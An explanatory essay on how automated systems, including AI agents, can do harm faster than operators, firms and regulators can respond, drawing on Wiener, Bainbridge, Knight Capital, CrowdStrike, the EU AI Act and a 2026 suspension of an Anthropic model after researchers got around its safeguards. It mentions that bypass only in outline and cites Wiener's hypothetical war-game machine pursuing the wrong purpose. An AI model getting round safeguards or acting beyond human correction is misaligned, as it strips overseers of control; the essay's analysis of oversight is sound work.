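# Speed gaps between automated systems and human institutions as a source of lost control

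## What is the argument that machines can outrun human control?

People lose control of an automated system when it does harm faster than they can notice and respond. An automated system here is any machine or program that carries out a task by itself once started, such as a share-trading program, a missile defence battery, software that copies itself from computer to computer, or an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to take many actions in a row toward a goal. "People" includes the system's operator, the firm that owns it, the agency that regulates it and the court that hears the case afterwards. They respond at very different speeds, so an engineer may have ample time to stop a failure that a regulator learns about only after it has happened.

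The argument behind the claim has four premises:

1. An automated system can fail, in the sense that it does something its operators did not intend.
2. Harm accumulates for as long as the failure lasts.
3. People need some minimum time to respond, however good their training and equipment.
4. If the harm is complete within that time, their formal authority over the system does not help.

A person can therefore have every power over a system, including a working off switch, and still be unable to affect how a particular failure turns out. The argument applies even if the machine is neither intelligent nor hostile.

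The first premise is the least controversial. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016), a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, gives an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at the lowest rate, a million-line program contains about a hundred errors. A system can also fail without any error in its code, by following its instructions exactly when the operator wanted something else.

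The second premise holds only if the system keeps acting after it starts to go wrong and the harm is hard to undo, as with a missile strike but not a mistaken transfer that a bank can reverse. The third premise has to be settled by measurement, and the fourth depends on what "control" means.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, because disruption alone can put their goals out of reach. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, include time in their definition of control, which is the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". They also distinguish technical control, which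 exists if someone could stop the system, from institutional control, which exists if identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. Under either paper's definition of control, the fourth premise is close to true by definition, so most of the disagreement must be about the second and third.

People can keep control of a machine that acts too fast for them to intervene if they can predict its behavior well enough. Scharre counts two components of effective control, the ability to predict what the system will do in the place where it is used and the ability to correct it when it does something else. A car's airbag inflates far too quickly for a driver to intervene, but nobody thinks that drivers have lost control of their airbags, because engineers can predict an airbag well enough that correction hardly matters. The argument therefore applies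 only where prediction is unreliable, since control then depends on correction, which takes time.

### Decision loops and response time

An automated system works in a decision loop, in which it repeatedly takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out. A trading program may complete thousands of these loops while its supervisor completes one. The supervisor's response time runs from the start of a failure to an effective correction, and includes detecting the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, and acting. The speed gap is the difference between how fast the system does harm and how fast the people responsible for it can respond.

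The four parts are worth keeping separate because detecting a problem quickly does not guarantee a quick response overall. Scharre recounts the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice disabled the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots correctly identified the fault within eleven seconds, but they then misread the aircraft's behaviour and never understood it. The aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic with 228 people aboard.

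Chin and colleagues describe a similar human loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, which bad timing can disrupt at any stage. An indicator may lag behind events, or the people deciding may freeze. A sound correction may arrive at the wrong moment and have no effect, or push the system further off course.

How much response time matters depends on when a person can intervene. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to approve each action before taking it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Scharre adds a third arrangement, the human out of the loop, in which nobody can intervene until the task is over. A household thermostat works this way while its owner is out.

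With a human in the loop, the machine must wait for approval before each action, so it runs at human pace. If the system starts to fail, the supervisor can refuse the next action, and a single wrong approval lets through only one wrong action. This works only if the person has enough information to judge each request and actually does so. With a human on the loop, the machine runs at its own speed without waiting for approval, and the number of wrong actions it takes depends on how quickly the supervisor responds. Scharre calls it "the illusion of control" to give an inattentive passenger a steering wheel in a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic. The same wheel may be useful in a slow car with an attentive supervisor.

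### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, raised this worry before any of these systems existed. He gave a lecture on it in December 1959, and *Science* printed a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener granted that in principle people can sooner or later understand any machine they make, but argued that understanding it may take longer than the machine takes to finish. Human criticism then "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He therefore rejected the reasoning that people can interfere with a machine whenever they like because nothing can come out of it that they have not put in. He gave the example of a driver whose reaction to what he sees stops the car only after it has hit the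 wall.

Wiener thought most of the difficulty in responding to a fast machine lay in detecting and understanding the problem. He compared the machine's supervisor to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel where his limbs are. A bigger or closer off switch would not be enough, because a supervisor with a perfectly good switch may still, in Wiener's words, "not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

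One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A bottling line is slow compared with a computer, but information reaches the owner even more slowly. Wiener concluded that this kind of trouble arises whenever two controllers working together operate on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

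Norbert Wiener argued that if a machine's action is so fast and irrevocable that nobody can step in before it is complete, people had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave the machine is the one they really want. The case he feared most was a learning machine, trained on war games, that controls the button in a nuclear war and wins on points at the cost of national survival. In that example, the machine has the wrong purpose and acts too fast for people to correct a mistake they might otherwise have caught.

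Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had taught a computer to play checkers better than he did, replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces his central claim that "A machine is not a genie". Samuel argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's rules. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes the passage where Samuel contradicts Wiener by name.

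This is a serious reply to the idea, also raised by Wiener, that machines might come to dominate their makers, but a much weaker reply to the argument about speed. Samuel's exception for malfunctions concedes the first premise, and the bottle factory ruins its owner by following its instructions to the letter, with no will of its own. Samuel and Wiener hardly differed on speed itself. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reported Samuel's explanation of why his checkers program beat him: its memory, accuracy and speed let it finish in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years.

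Samuel later made a better case, based on history. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commenting on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) called the fears "largely unjustified" and pointed to the good that computers had done. Two decades without a disaster are evidence about how often fast systems had been placed where they could do great harm unwatched. They are weaker evidence about systems that are faster or control more. In the same comments, Samuel noted how much faster and more complex computers had become since Wiener's early writing on them.

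### Damage potential

Wiener left his argument in words. Scharre came closer to something one could calculate, with a quantity he calls damage potential: the harm a failing system can do before anyone corrects it. For a weapon that selects its own targets, he lists five things that determine it:

- the inherent hazard of the task, so that a system dropping 2,000-pound bombs rates higher than one armed with a taser;
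- the time between failure and correction;
- the speed of engagements, meaning how quickly the weapon can attack one target after another;
- magazine depth, the total ammunition on board;
- geographic reach.

These reduce to a simple formula:

harm before correction = harm per action × actions per second × response time

The harm from a weapon is the smaller of *h* × *r* × *T* and *L*, where *h* is the harm per action, *r* is the rate of action, *T* is the response time and *L* is the ceiling on total harm. Hazard sets *h*, and the speed of engagements sets *r*. Magazine depth and reach set *L*, because a weapon does no further damage once it has no ammunition or nothing left in range.

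In an invented example, a shop's faulty refund program starts paying $50 refunds to customers who are owed nothing. It makes 20 payments a second from an account that holds $2 million, and the staff need ten minutes to stop it. The shop loses $600,000 ($50 × 20 payments a second × 600 seconds). The table varies the two quantities that the shop might change, and all its figures are made up.

| Payments per second | Response time | Loss before correction |
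|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 minutes | $600,000 |
| 10 | 10 minutes | $300,000 |
| 20 | 5 minutes | $300,000 |
| 200 | 10 minutes | $2,000,000 |
| 100 | 10 minutes | $2,000,000 |
| 200 | 5 minutes | $2,000,000 |
| 100 | 5 minutes | $1,500,000 |

In the first three rows, halving the rate and halving the response time have the same effect, so the shop can reduce this loss equally well by slowing the program or speeding up the staff. It also needs to know how the staff spend the ten minutes. If they take six minutes to notice the fault and half a minute to press buttons, an instant off switch saves only $30,000.

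The last four rows differ because the program now reaches the ceiling. At 200 payments a second, it empties the account in 200 seconds, so a ten-minute response saves no more than a week-long one. Halving either the payment rate or the ten-minute response time saves nothing, but halving both lets staff intervene before the money is gone. In general, people save something only if their response time is shorter than *L* ÷ (*h* × *r*), the time the system takes to exhaust what there is to lose. This condition is the fourth premise expressed numerically. It also shows that real improvements in supervision can make no difference to the outcome.

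Running many copies of a system can produce a high rate of damage even if each copy is slow. Scharre points out that identical systems share their flaws, so a military has to consider the combined damage that all the copies in operation could do. Fifty copies of the refund program, each paying one wrong refund every two and a half seconds, together lose money as fast as the single program in the first row.

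The formula is a simplification. It assumes that every action is equally harmful and that the rate is constant, but when software spreads by copying itself, the rate grows as the failure continues. It doesn't account for harm that someone can later reverse. It also assumes that the correction works and has no downsides, which may be fair for a refund program but is doubtful for an aircraft in flight.

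### Three claims about speed

So far the formula supports only the conclusion that, other things equal, faster systems do more damage before someone stops them. Discussions of the subject often treat this as support for a stronger conclusion, but there are three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Speed causes failures. At a slower pace the failure would not have started.
2. Speed makes failures worse. The failure would have started anyway, but the system did more harm before anyone corrected it.
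3. Speed makes failures impossible to stop. The harm reached its limit before even the quickest human response could have taken effect.

If a clerk has entered a wrong figure in the refund program's price table, the program will pay out wrong amounts at any speed, and running faster only increases the loss. This fits the second claim but doesn't support the first. If the program instead pays faster than the ledger can record the payments, it can find the same customer still owed money and pay again. Speed is at least part of the cause here, because a slower program would have paid only after the ledger was updated. Even so, an engineer could reasonably blame the missing check between program and ledger, and one school of accident research would blame tight coupling rather than speed. In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part passes to the next with little slack to absorb it.

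Only the third claim, that people could not have responded in time, would justify saying that control was lost in the full sense. It is easy to assert on weak evidence, because people might have been able to stop a failure even if nobody did. If the shop took ten minutes to respond because the only person with the password was at lunch, a better-run shop might have saved most of the money, and the problem was how the firm was organised. Testing the claim therefore requires comparing the time to exhaustion with the shortest response time that competent people could manage. The claim applies only to people, since an automatic cut-off can work on the same time scale as the fault.

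The practical advice also differs. If speed caused the failure, faster supervisors do not prevent the next one. If speed only made the failure worse, slowing the machines and speeding up the supervisors work equally well, as in the first rows of the table. If the failure was beyond stopping, hiring quicker staff wastes money unless their response time falls below the threshold. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply a similar comparison to the development of AI itself. They want laboratories to publish two clocks, the time taken to build a system and the time taken to check it, and they attribute the gap to choices developers make under competition rather than to a limit of science.

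The stock market crash of 2010, computer worms, automated weapons and AI agents must each be judged against the three claims separately, because a single case can support one claim and count against another. For example, a fault may have an ordinary human cause unrelated to speed, yet still run its course before anyone could have stopped it.

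## How quickly can a person or a firm step in?

A driver who is waiting for a signal can brake in under a second, but a company typically takes about two weeks to notice an intruder in its computer network. That is more than a million times as long, and human reaction time accounts for almost none of the difference.

### Drivers and automated cars

Researchers have very thoroughly measured how quickly drivers take back control from an automated car. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator while the car drives itself, until the car sounds a warning or a hazard appears. The takeover time runs from that moment until the driver steers, brakes or presses a button.

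Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 of these studies, with 4,556 participants and 520 average times, one for each group and condition. Those averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. In one experiment near the fast end, people who only had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. This is close to a simple reaction time because they had nothing to work out, although it includes getting a foot onto the pedal. In the slowest experiment, the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and they took over after about 20 seconds.

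Those drivers could presumably have taken over faster, since Zhang and colleagues found that drivers take longer when they have more time, for example to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. Having more time added 1.35 seconds on average, and holding a phone or another device added 1.33. Drivers who had already taken over once in the experiment were about a second quicker the next time. Age made no consistent difference, perhaps because older drivers make up for slower reactions with more caution.

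The 2.72-second mean is too high to serve as the minimum human response time and too low to serve as a safe allowance. The averages leave out participants who never responded, and most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, warns that takeover times have a long tail of drivers who need far more than the average. It also cites data from four car manufacturers covering 1,143 takeovers, where the means ran from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

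Drivers also need time after they touch the controls before they can correct the car effectively. For ten experiments, Liang and colleagues subtracted the drivers' takeover time from the total time recommended in each experiment. On average, about 6 seconds remained, on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. A car at 120 km/h covers about 290 metres in those eight or nine seconds. The 6-second figure is rough because half of the experiments compared only two time allowances, and the longer one was recommended.

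In 486 of the 520 experimental cases that Zhang and colleagues collected, the car also alerted the driver that it needed help. A supervisor whose machine fails without an alert has to notice the failure before responding.

### Why responding takes longer than reacting

In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why stepping in is difficult. She was writing mainly about chemical plants, power stations and other continuous processes, where a computer runs the plant and an operator watches in case something goes wrong. She argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate, including taking over when the system fails.

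Watching is the first of those tasks. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance, dating back to 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, until the fault is too large to control.

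Once operators have noticed a problem, they need to know what state the plant is in. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand would come to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a computer has had no such preparation, so they can act quickly only on minimal information. A formerly expert operator who is out of practice may also overcorrect and make the process oscillate, and then be unable to tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or the effect of their own adjustment.

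Bainbridge also saw that when a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information, even an alert operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable. The alternative is to make the computer decide at a rate and by methods that the operator can follow, even if that is technically less efficient.

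Her advice depends on how much time a failure allows:

- If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically.
- If the process can safely run on for several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand.
- If there is less time than that, heavily practised responses may buy some.
- If the failure takes only a few seconds, the response has to be automatic. Where a reliable automatic response is impossible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

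*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper that reports no new experiment, and the half-hour limit applies only to displays where little happens. Still, Strauch (2017), in a later assessment also titled *Ironies of Automation*, concluded that the problems Bainbridge raised remained unresolved despite decades of research and many accident investigations. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to the field's habit of treating variability in human performance as a defect to remove. It argues that few of the usual safety measures would work unless people adapted them to circumstances, which is a good reason to keep people involved but doesn't make them any quicker.

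### Intruders in a computer network

Detection is especially hard for security teams because intruders try to stay hidden. The time an intruder spends inside a network before anybody detects it is called "dwell time". *M-Trends 2026* (Mandiant, 2026), the security firm's annual report on break-ins it has investigated, gives a median dwell time of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 in the previous period. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to a subset of intruders who settle in edge devices, the equipment at the boundary of a network, which often lacks the usual monitoring.

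Mandiant sells help with break-ins, so it has an interest in alarming numbers, and its clients may not be typical. Washington State doesn't have that interest, and its law requires organisations to report a breach of personal data to the attorney general if it affects more than 500 residents (Washington State Attorney General's Office, 2024). *Washington State Attorney General's Office 2019 Data Breach Report* (Dissent, 2020) quotes the state's figures for the average "lifecycle" of a breach, which were 139 days in 2018 and 277 in 2019. These figures are older, and a few very long breaches can raise an average much more than a median. Still, they give no reason to think that Mandiant's figure of two weeks is exaggerated.

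The measurements form a scale, though each one times a different part of the response.

| Response | Time | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking at a red stop sign (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.87 seconds, mean | Sign appears | Driver brakes |
| Taking over an automated car (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.72 seconds, mean; study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 | Warning or hazard appears | Driver first steers, brakes or presses a button |
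| Getting the feel of a running plant (Bainbridge) | 15 to 30 minutes | Operator enters the control room | Operator takes control |
| Noticing an intruder (Mandiant) | 14 days, median | Intruder gets in | Somebody detects the intrusion |

Only the last row includes the time to discover a problem that nobody has announced, and after that the team still has to work out what the intruder has reached and remove the intruder. Two weeks is not the minimum for firms in general, since most software faults are not deliberately hidden. The brokerage Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop a fault in 2012, even though the evidence of it was easy to see.

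### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US listed shares. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an enforcement order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the US stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The router still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it from sending more orders once the customer had all the shares requested. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was filled.

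In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for the New York Stock Exchange's new programme for small investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed that the flag would still start Power Peg on that server.

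The first signs of trouble were automatic emails that one of Knight's internal systems began sending staff at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. The emails named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled", and the system sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, the eighth server processed 212 customer orders and kept sending out new orders for each one, however many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. This left it holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.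 It eventually lost over $460 million on these positions.

Senior staff at Knight noticed a problem right at the opening, when they saw a large volume of positions building up in an account that the firm used, among other things, for trades its systems could not match to an order. As on Air France Flight 447, people took longer to understand the problem than to notice it. The account mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not readily tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring screen lagged under heavy trading and showed inaccurate figures. It also raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them by heart.

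Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology team tried to find the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, an understandable guess because that code was the latest change. The flag then started Power Peg on those servers too, sending even more bad orders to the market.

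Knight's loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averaged about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. In terms of the damage formula, Knight lost an average of $115 per trade, at nearly 1,500 trades a second, for 2,700 seconds. The actual rate must have changed when the attempted repair brought in more servers, and the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight could close its positions. At the average rate, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million.

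Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the positions piled up. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, and at that rate they would have passed the limit almost at once, too soon for a person watching a screen to enforce it. Software could have enforced it in time, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that would stop orders.

Ordinary mistakes caused this failure, and the faulty code would have sent unwanted orders at any speed. But speed made the failure far worse, and the SEC wrote that fast automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Knight still had time to prevent most of the loss. The emails began about an hour and a half before the opening, which is twice as long as the bad trading lasted. Once trading began, Knight could have disconnected the router without first understanding the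 fault. A brokerage loses business when it disconnects, but unlike an aircraft in flight, it can stop safely.

The SEC's case concerned whether Knight's controls met a market access rule, so its investigators were bound to look for missing controls, but they identified specific ones. A second technician's check or a procedure for reading the emails could have prevented the failure, and staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Earlier, in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had used leftover test data to quote prices in the live market, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without considering whether its other systems could send bad orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the charges over the August failure, according to the SEC (2013).

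### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

Knight had suffered most of the damage by the time the bad orders stopped. The security company CrowdStrike removed the cause of its failure in just over an hour, but its customers spent days repairing the damage.

CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows on its customers' computers and receives frequent updates about new methods of attack. On 19 July 2024, one update supplied 21 pieces of data to software built to take 20. When the software tried to use the extra one, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a program that checks updates before release had a bug and passed the faulty file. The company relied on that program, a test from March and the success of four earlier updates of the same kind.

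CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. In that time it crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, or over 100,000 a minute on average. Withdrawing the update still protected many machines, because computers that were offline during those 78 minutes were unaffected.

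Withdrawing the update did nothing for the machines that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes manual repairs at first, and automated methods only from 22 July. By the company's count, more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online by the evening of 24 July and about 99% by the evening of 29 July, almost eleven days after the release. Reaching 99% took about 200 times as long as withdrawing the update.

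These percentages probably make the recovery look faster than it was for the customers affected. They compare all of CrowdStrike's Windows installations, including those that never crashed, with the week before, so the missing 3% on 24 July may have been a much larger share of the machines that crashed. A business may also still be catching up after its installations are back online. The count normally varies by about 1% from week to week, though, so 99% is close to normal.

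The damage formula has to change for a case like this, because each crashed computer goes on costing its owner money until somebody repairs it:

harm = machines crashed per minute × minutes until withdrawal × cost per machine-hour × average hours until repair

If CrowdStrike had withdrawn the update in 39 minutes, roughly half as many machines would have crashed, but each would have needed the same repair. CrowdStrike's engineers could withdraw the update centrally, whereas technicians in thousands of other organisations had to do much of the early repair work. One change CrowdStrike announced afterwards was to release updates to a small group of machines first, which reduces the number that crash before anyone notices a fault. The automated methods it introduced on 22 July shortened the repair, but customers had already been working on it for three days.

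## How quickly can regulators, courts and legislatures act?

Governments usually take months or years to respond to a failure. Some officials can act within hours, but only if a law has already given them the power and somebody within their reach can carry out the order.

### The pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls it "the pacing problem" when technology moves faster than governance and regulation. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he added that regulators traditionally ask whether a product is safe and whether it works, so new questions about privacy or autonomy can fall outside their authority. Larry Downes had already stated the idea as a law in a 2009 book, writing that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally (quoted in Technology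 Liberation Front, 2018).

Wallach and Marchant argue that regulators will predictably have no suitable measures ready when a fast-moving technology starts to affect society, and that any rules they rush through will probably be obsolete by the time they take effect. This forecast fits rules written around one design, which need rewriting as soon as engineers change the design, better than it fits general rules such as a ban on fraud, which covers chatbots as well as telephone calls.

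The pacing problem, in which law changes more slowly than technology, differs from the speed gap, which concerns whether anybody can correct a single failure in time. Legislatures have no part in that correction, but they can influence the next failure by requiring a safeguard or giving somebody the authority to act. When they are slow, the same weakness stays open while the technology changes. If a technology changes substantially every six months and a rule takes six years, the rule arrives twelve versions late, although it may still work if the weakness has stayed the same.

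### From noticing to appeal

An official response can have five stages: noticing a problem, investigating it, making a rule, enforcing the rule, and hearing appeals.

Regulators often notice problems late because they depend on firms to report them, and AI developers have sometimes disclosed incidents well after the fact. In October 2026, US bank regulators were still asking banks whether they used AI agents in cyber defence and how they could shut down autonomous systems, according to the Reuters sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Automation may help regulators notice sooner. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi (2026), head of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), said the regulator was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" for monitoring wholesale markets. The FCA's data sets run to a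 billion rows a day.

On 6 May 2010, share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. US regulators easily noticed the crash but needed far longer to explain it. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, investigated it together. The first three dates below come from the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

| Official response | Date | Time after the crash |
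|---|---|---|
| Preliminary findings | 18 May 2010 | 12 days |
| Full findings | 30 September 2010 | Almost 5 months |
| Advisory committee's recommendations | 18 February 2011 | Over 9 months |
| Charges against a trader | April 2015 | Almost 5 years |

The preliminary findings took twelve days, which was fast for the amount of work involved. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) quotes the SEC's description of the data, which covered more than 19 billion traded shares and the best quotes for over 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day. Fast trading slows investigations because a few minutes of it leave an enormous record to reconstruct. *FX comment* still called the preliminary findings "not very illuminating", because they amounted to six hypotheses about what had happened.

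However, officials can sometimes choose a sensible precaution within days, even when investigators take months to find the cause. By the time of the preliminary findings, the regulators already had a plan for all US stock exchanges to coordinate trading pauses when a share fell more than 10% in five minutes.

Enforcement is usually slower. The SEC's order against Knight Capital came in 2013, the year after the faulty trading. An order like that may deter other firms, but it came too late to reduce Knight's losses. A firm can also challenge an official decision in court, which takes even longer. In June 2026, the AI developer Anthropic was still fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

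Rulemaking can take longer than any of this. Rathi's example is Buy Now Pay Later, short-term credit that shops offer at the checkout, which took about six years to come under the FCA's authority. He said that "Legislation will never keep up", and that in some areas traditional rulemaking no longer works. But he also said that the FCA had not waited six years to intervene. As the head of a regulator, Rathi has a reason to favour powers that his agency can use at its own discretion. His example still shows that the date of a final rule can overstate how long a government took to respond, because officials may have acted well before then under existing powers.

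### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent attempt to legislate for AI as a whole. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force in 2024. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents.

The duties for "high-risk" uses, such as credit scoring, were due to start that August, but EU legislators postponed them to December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for systems built into other products. GFTN's *The Governance of Agentic AI and Frontier Models in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the European Parliament approved the change only shortly before the original deadline. Companies will therefore have had more than six years between the first draft and the first of these duties.

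AI agents became capable after the EU AI Act was drafted. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the Act covers agents in principle but fits them badly in practice. For example, Article 14 requires a stop button, which is useful if stopping the system leaves things in a safe state. But an agent that places orders or moves money may already have done something irreversible by the time a person presses it. The Act's data rules also assume that developers finish collecting data before they deploy a system, but an agent keeps taking in new information as it works. The technical standards that are supposed to turn the Act's general duties for high-risk systems into specific requirements have been delayed until late 2026.

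This looks like the pacing problem in both of its forms, with some duties not yet in force and others already dated. The failure is only partial, because the EU can update parts of the scheme without passing another law. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards committee to address agents explicitly and the EU's AI Office to issue guidance for the developers of general-purpose models. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant recommends a similar remedy for AI generally, namely soft law, which consists of codes, standards and guidance that no court directly enforces. Soft law is quick to revise, but companies can ignore it, and Marchant defends it only as better than the alternatives.

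British regulators chose to apply their existing rules to AI rather than write new ones, and have had similar trouble. In January 2026, a committee of MPs accused the Bank of England and the FCA of taking a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to serious harm, and in April both agreed to take steps in response. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports a later speech by the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden. She said the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that firms could not realistically have a person approve everything an agent does.

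### Powers granted in advance

Officials can skip most of the five stages if lawmakers have already given them an emergency power. California's banking regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023, the day after a run by its depositors. The regulator needed no new rule and no long inquiry into who was to blame. Even a day may sometimes be too slow. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that AI agents may move deposits faster than banks can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

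Courts also have emergency powers. Under the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The court then follows its usual procedure, and the other side doesn't have to wait long for a hearing because the order normally lapses within 14 days unless the judge extends it.

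Aviation regulators can ground a whole type of aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second of two crashes that together killed 346 people. It could have acted as quickly after the first crash, more than four months earlier, but it had not then concluded that the aircraft was unsafe. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to an earlier weakness in oversight, when the regulator let the manufacturer check its own aircraft.

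The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had been worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but never the most severe. In 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. FINMA said afterwards that its powers needed strengthening, so it may not have had everything it needed. Still, the case shows that officials who can act in a day may wait for years, and when they do, the speed of the final step matters very little.

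### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government cut off all users' access to an AI model within hours. Anthropic had released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

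Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter ordered the company to cut off access to its Fable and Mythos models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported the shutdown that night.

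The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Such a letter takes effect at once, whereas an agency writing an ordinary rule has to publish a draft and consider public comments. According to Just Security, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control semiconductor exports to China, but Rozenshtein writes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

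Officials acted because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the officials disagreed with Anthropic about how serious it was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that, in the company's own tests, several weaker models had found the same flaws and every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic also says researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong, both before and after the repair.

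Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, although it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the order.

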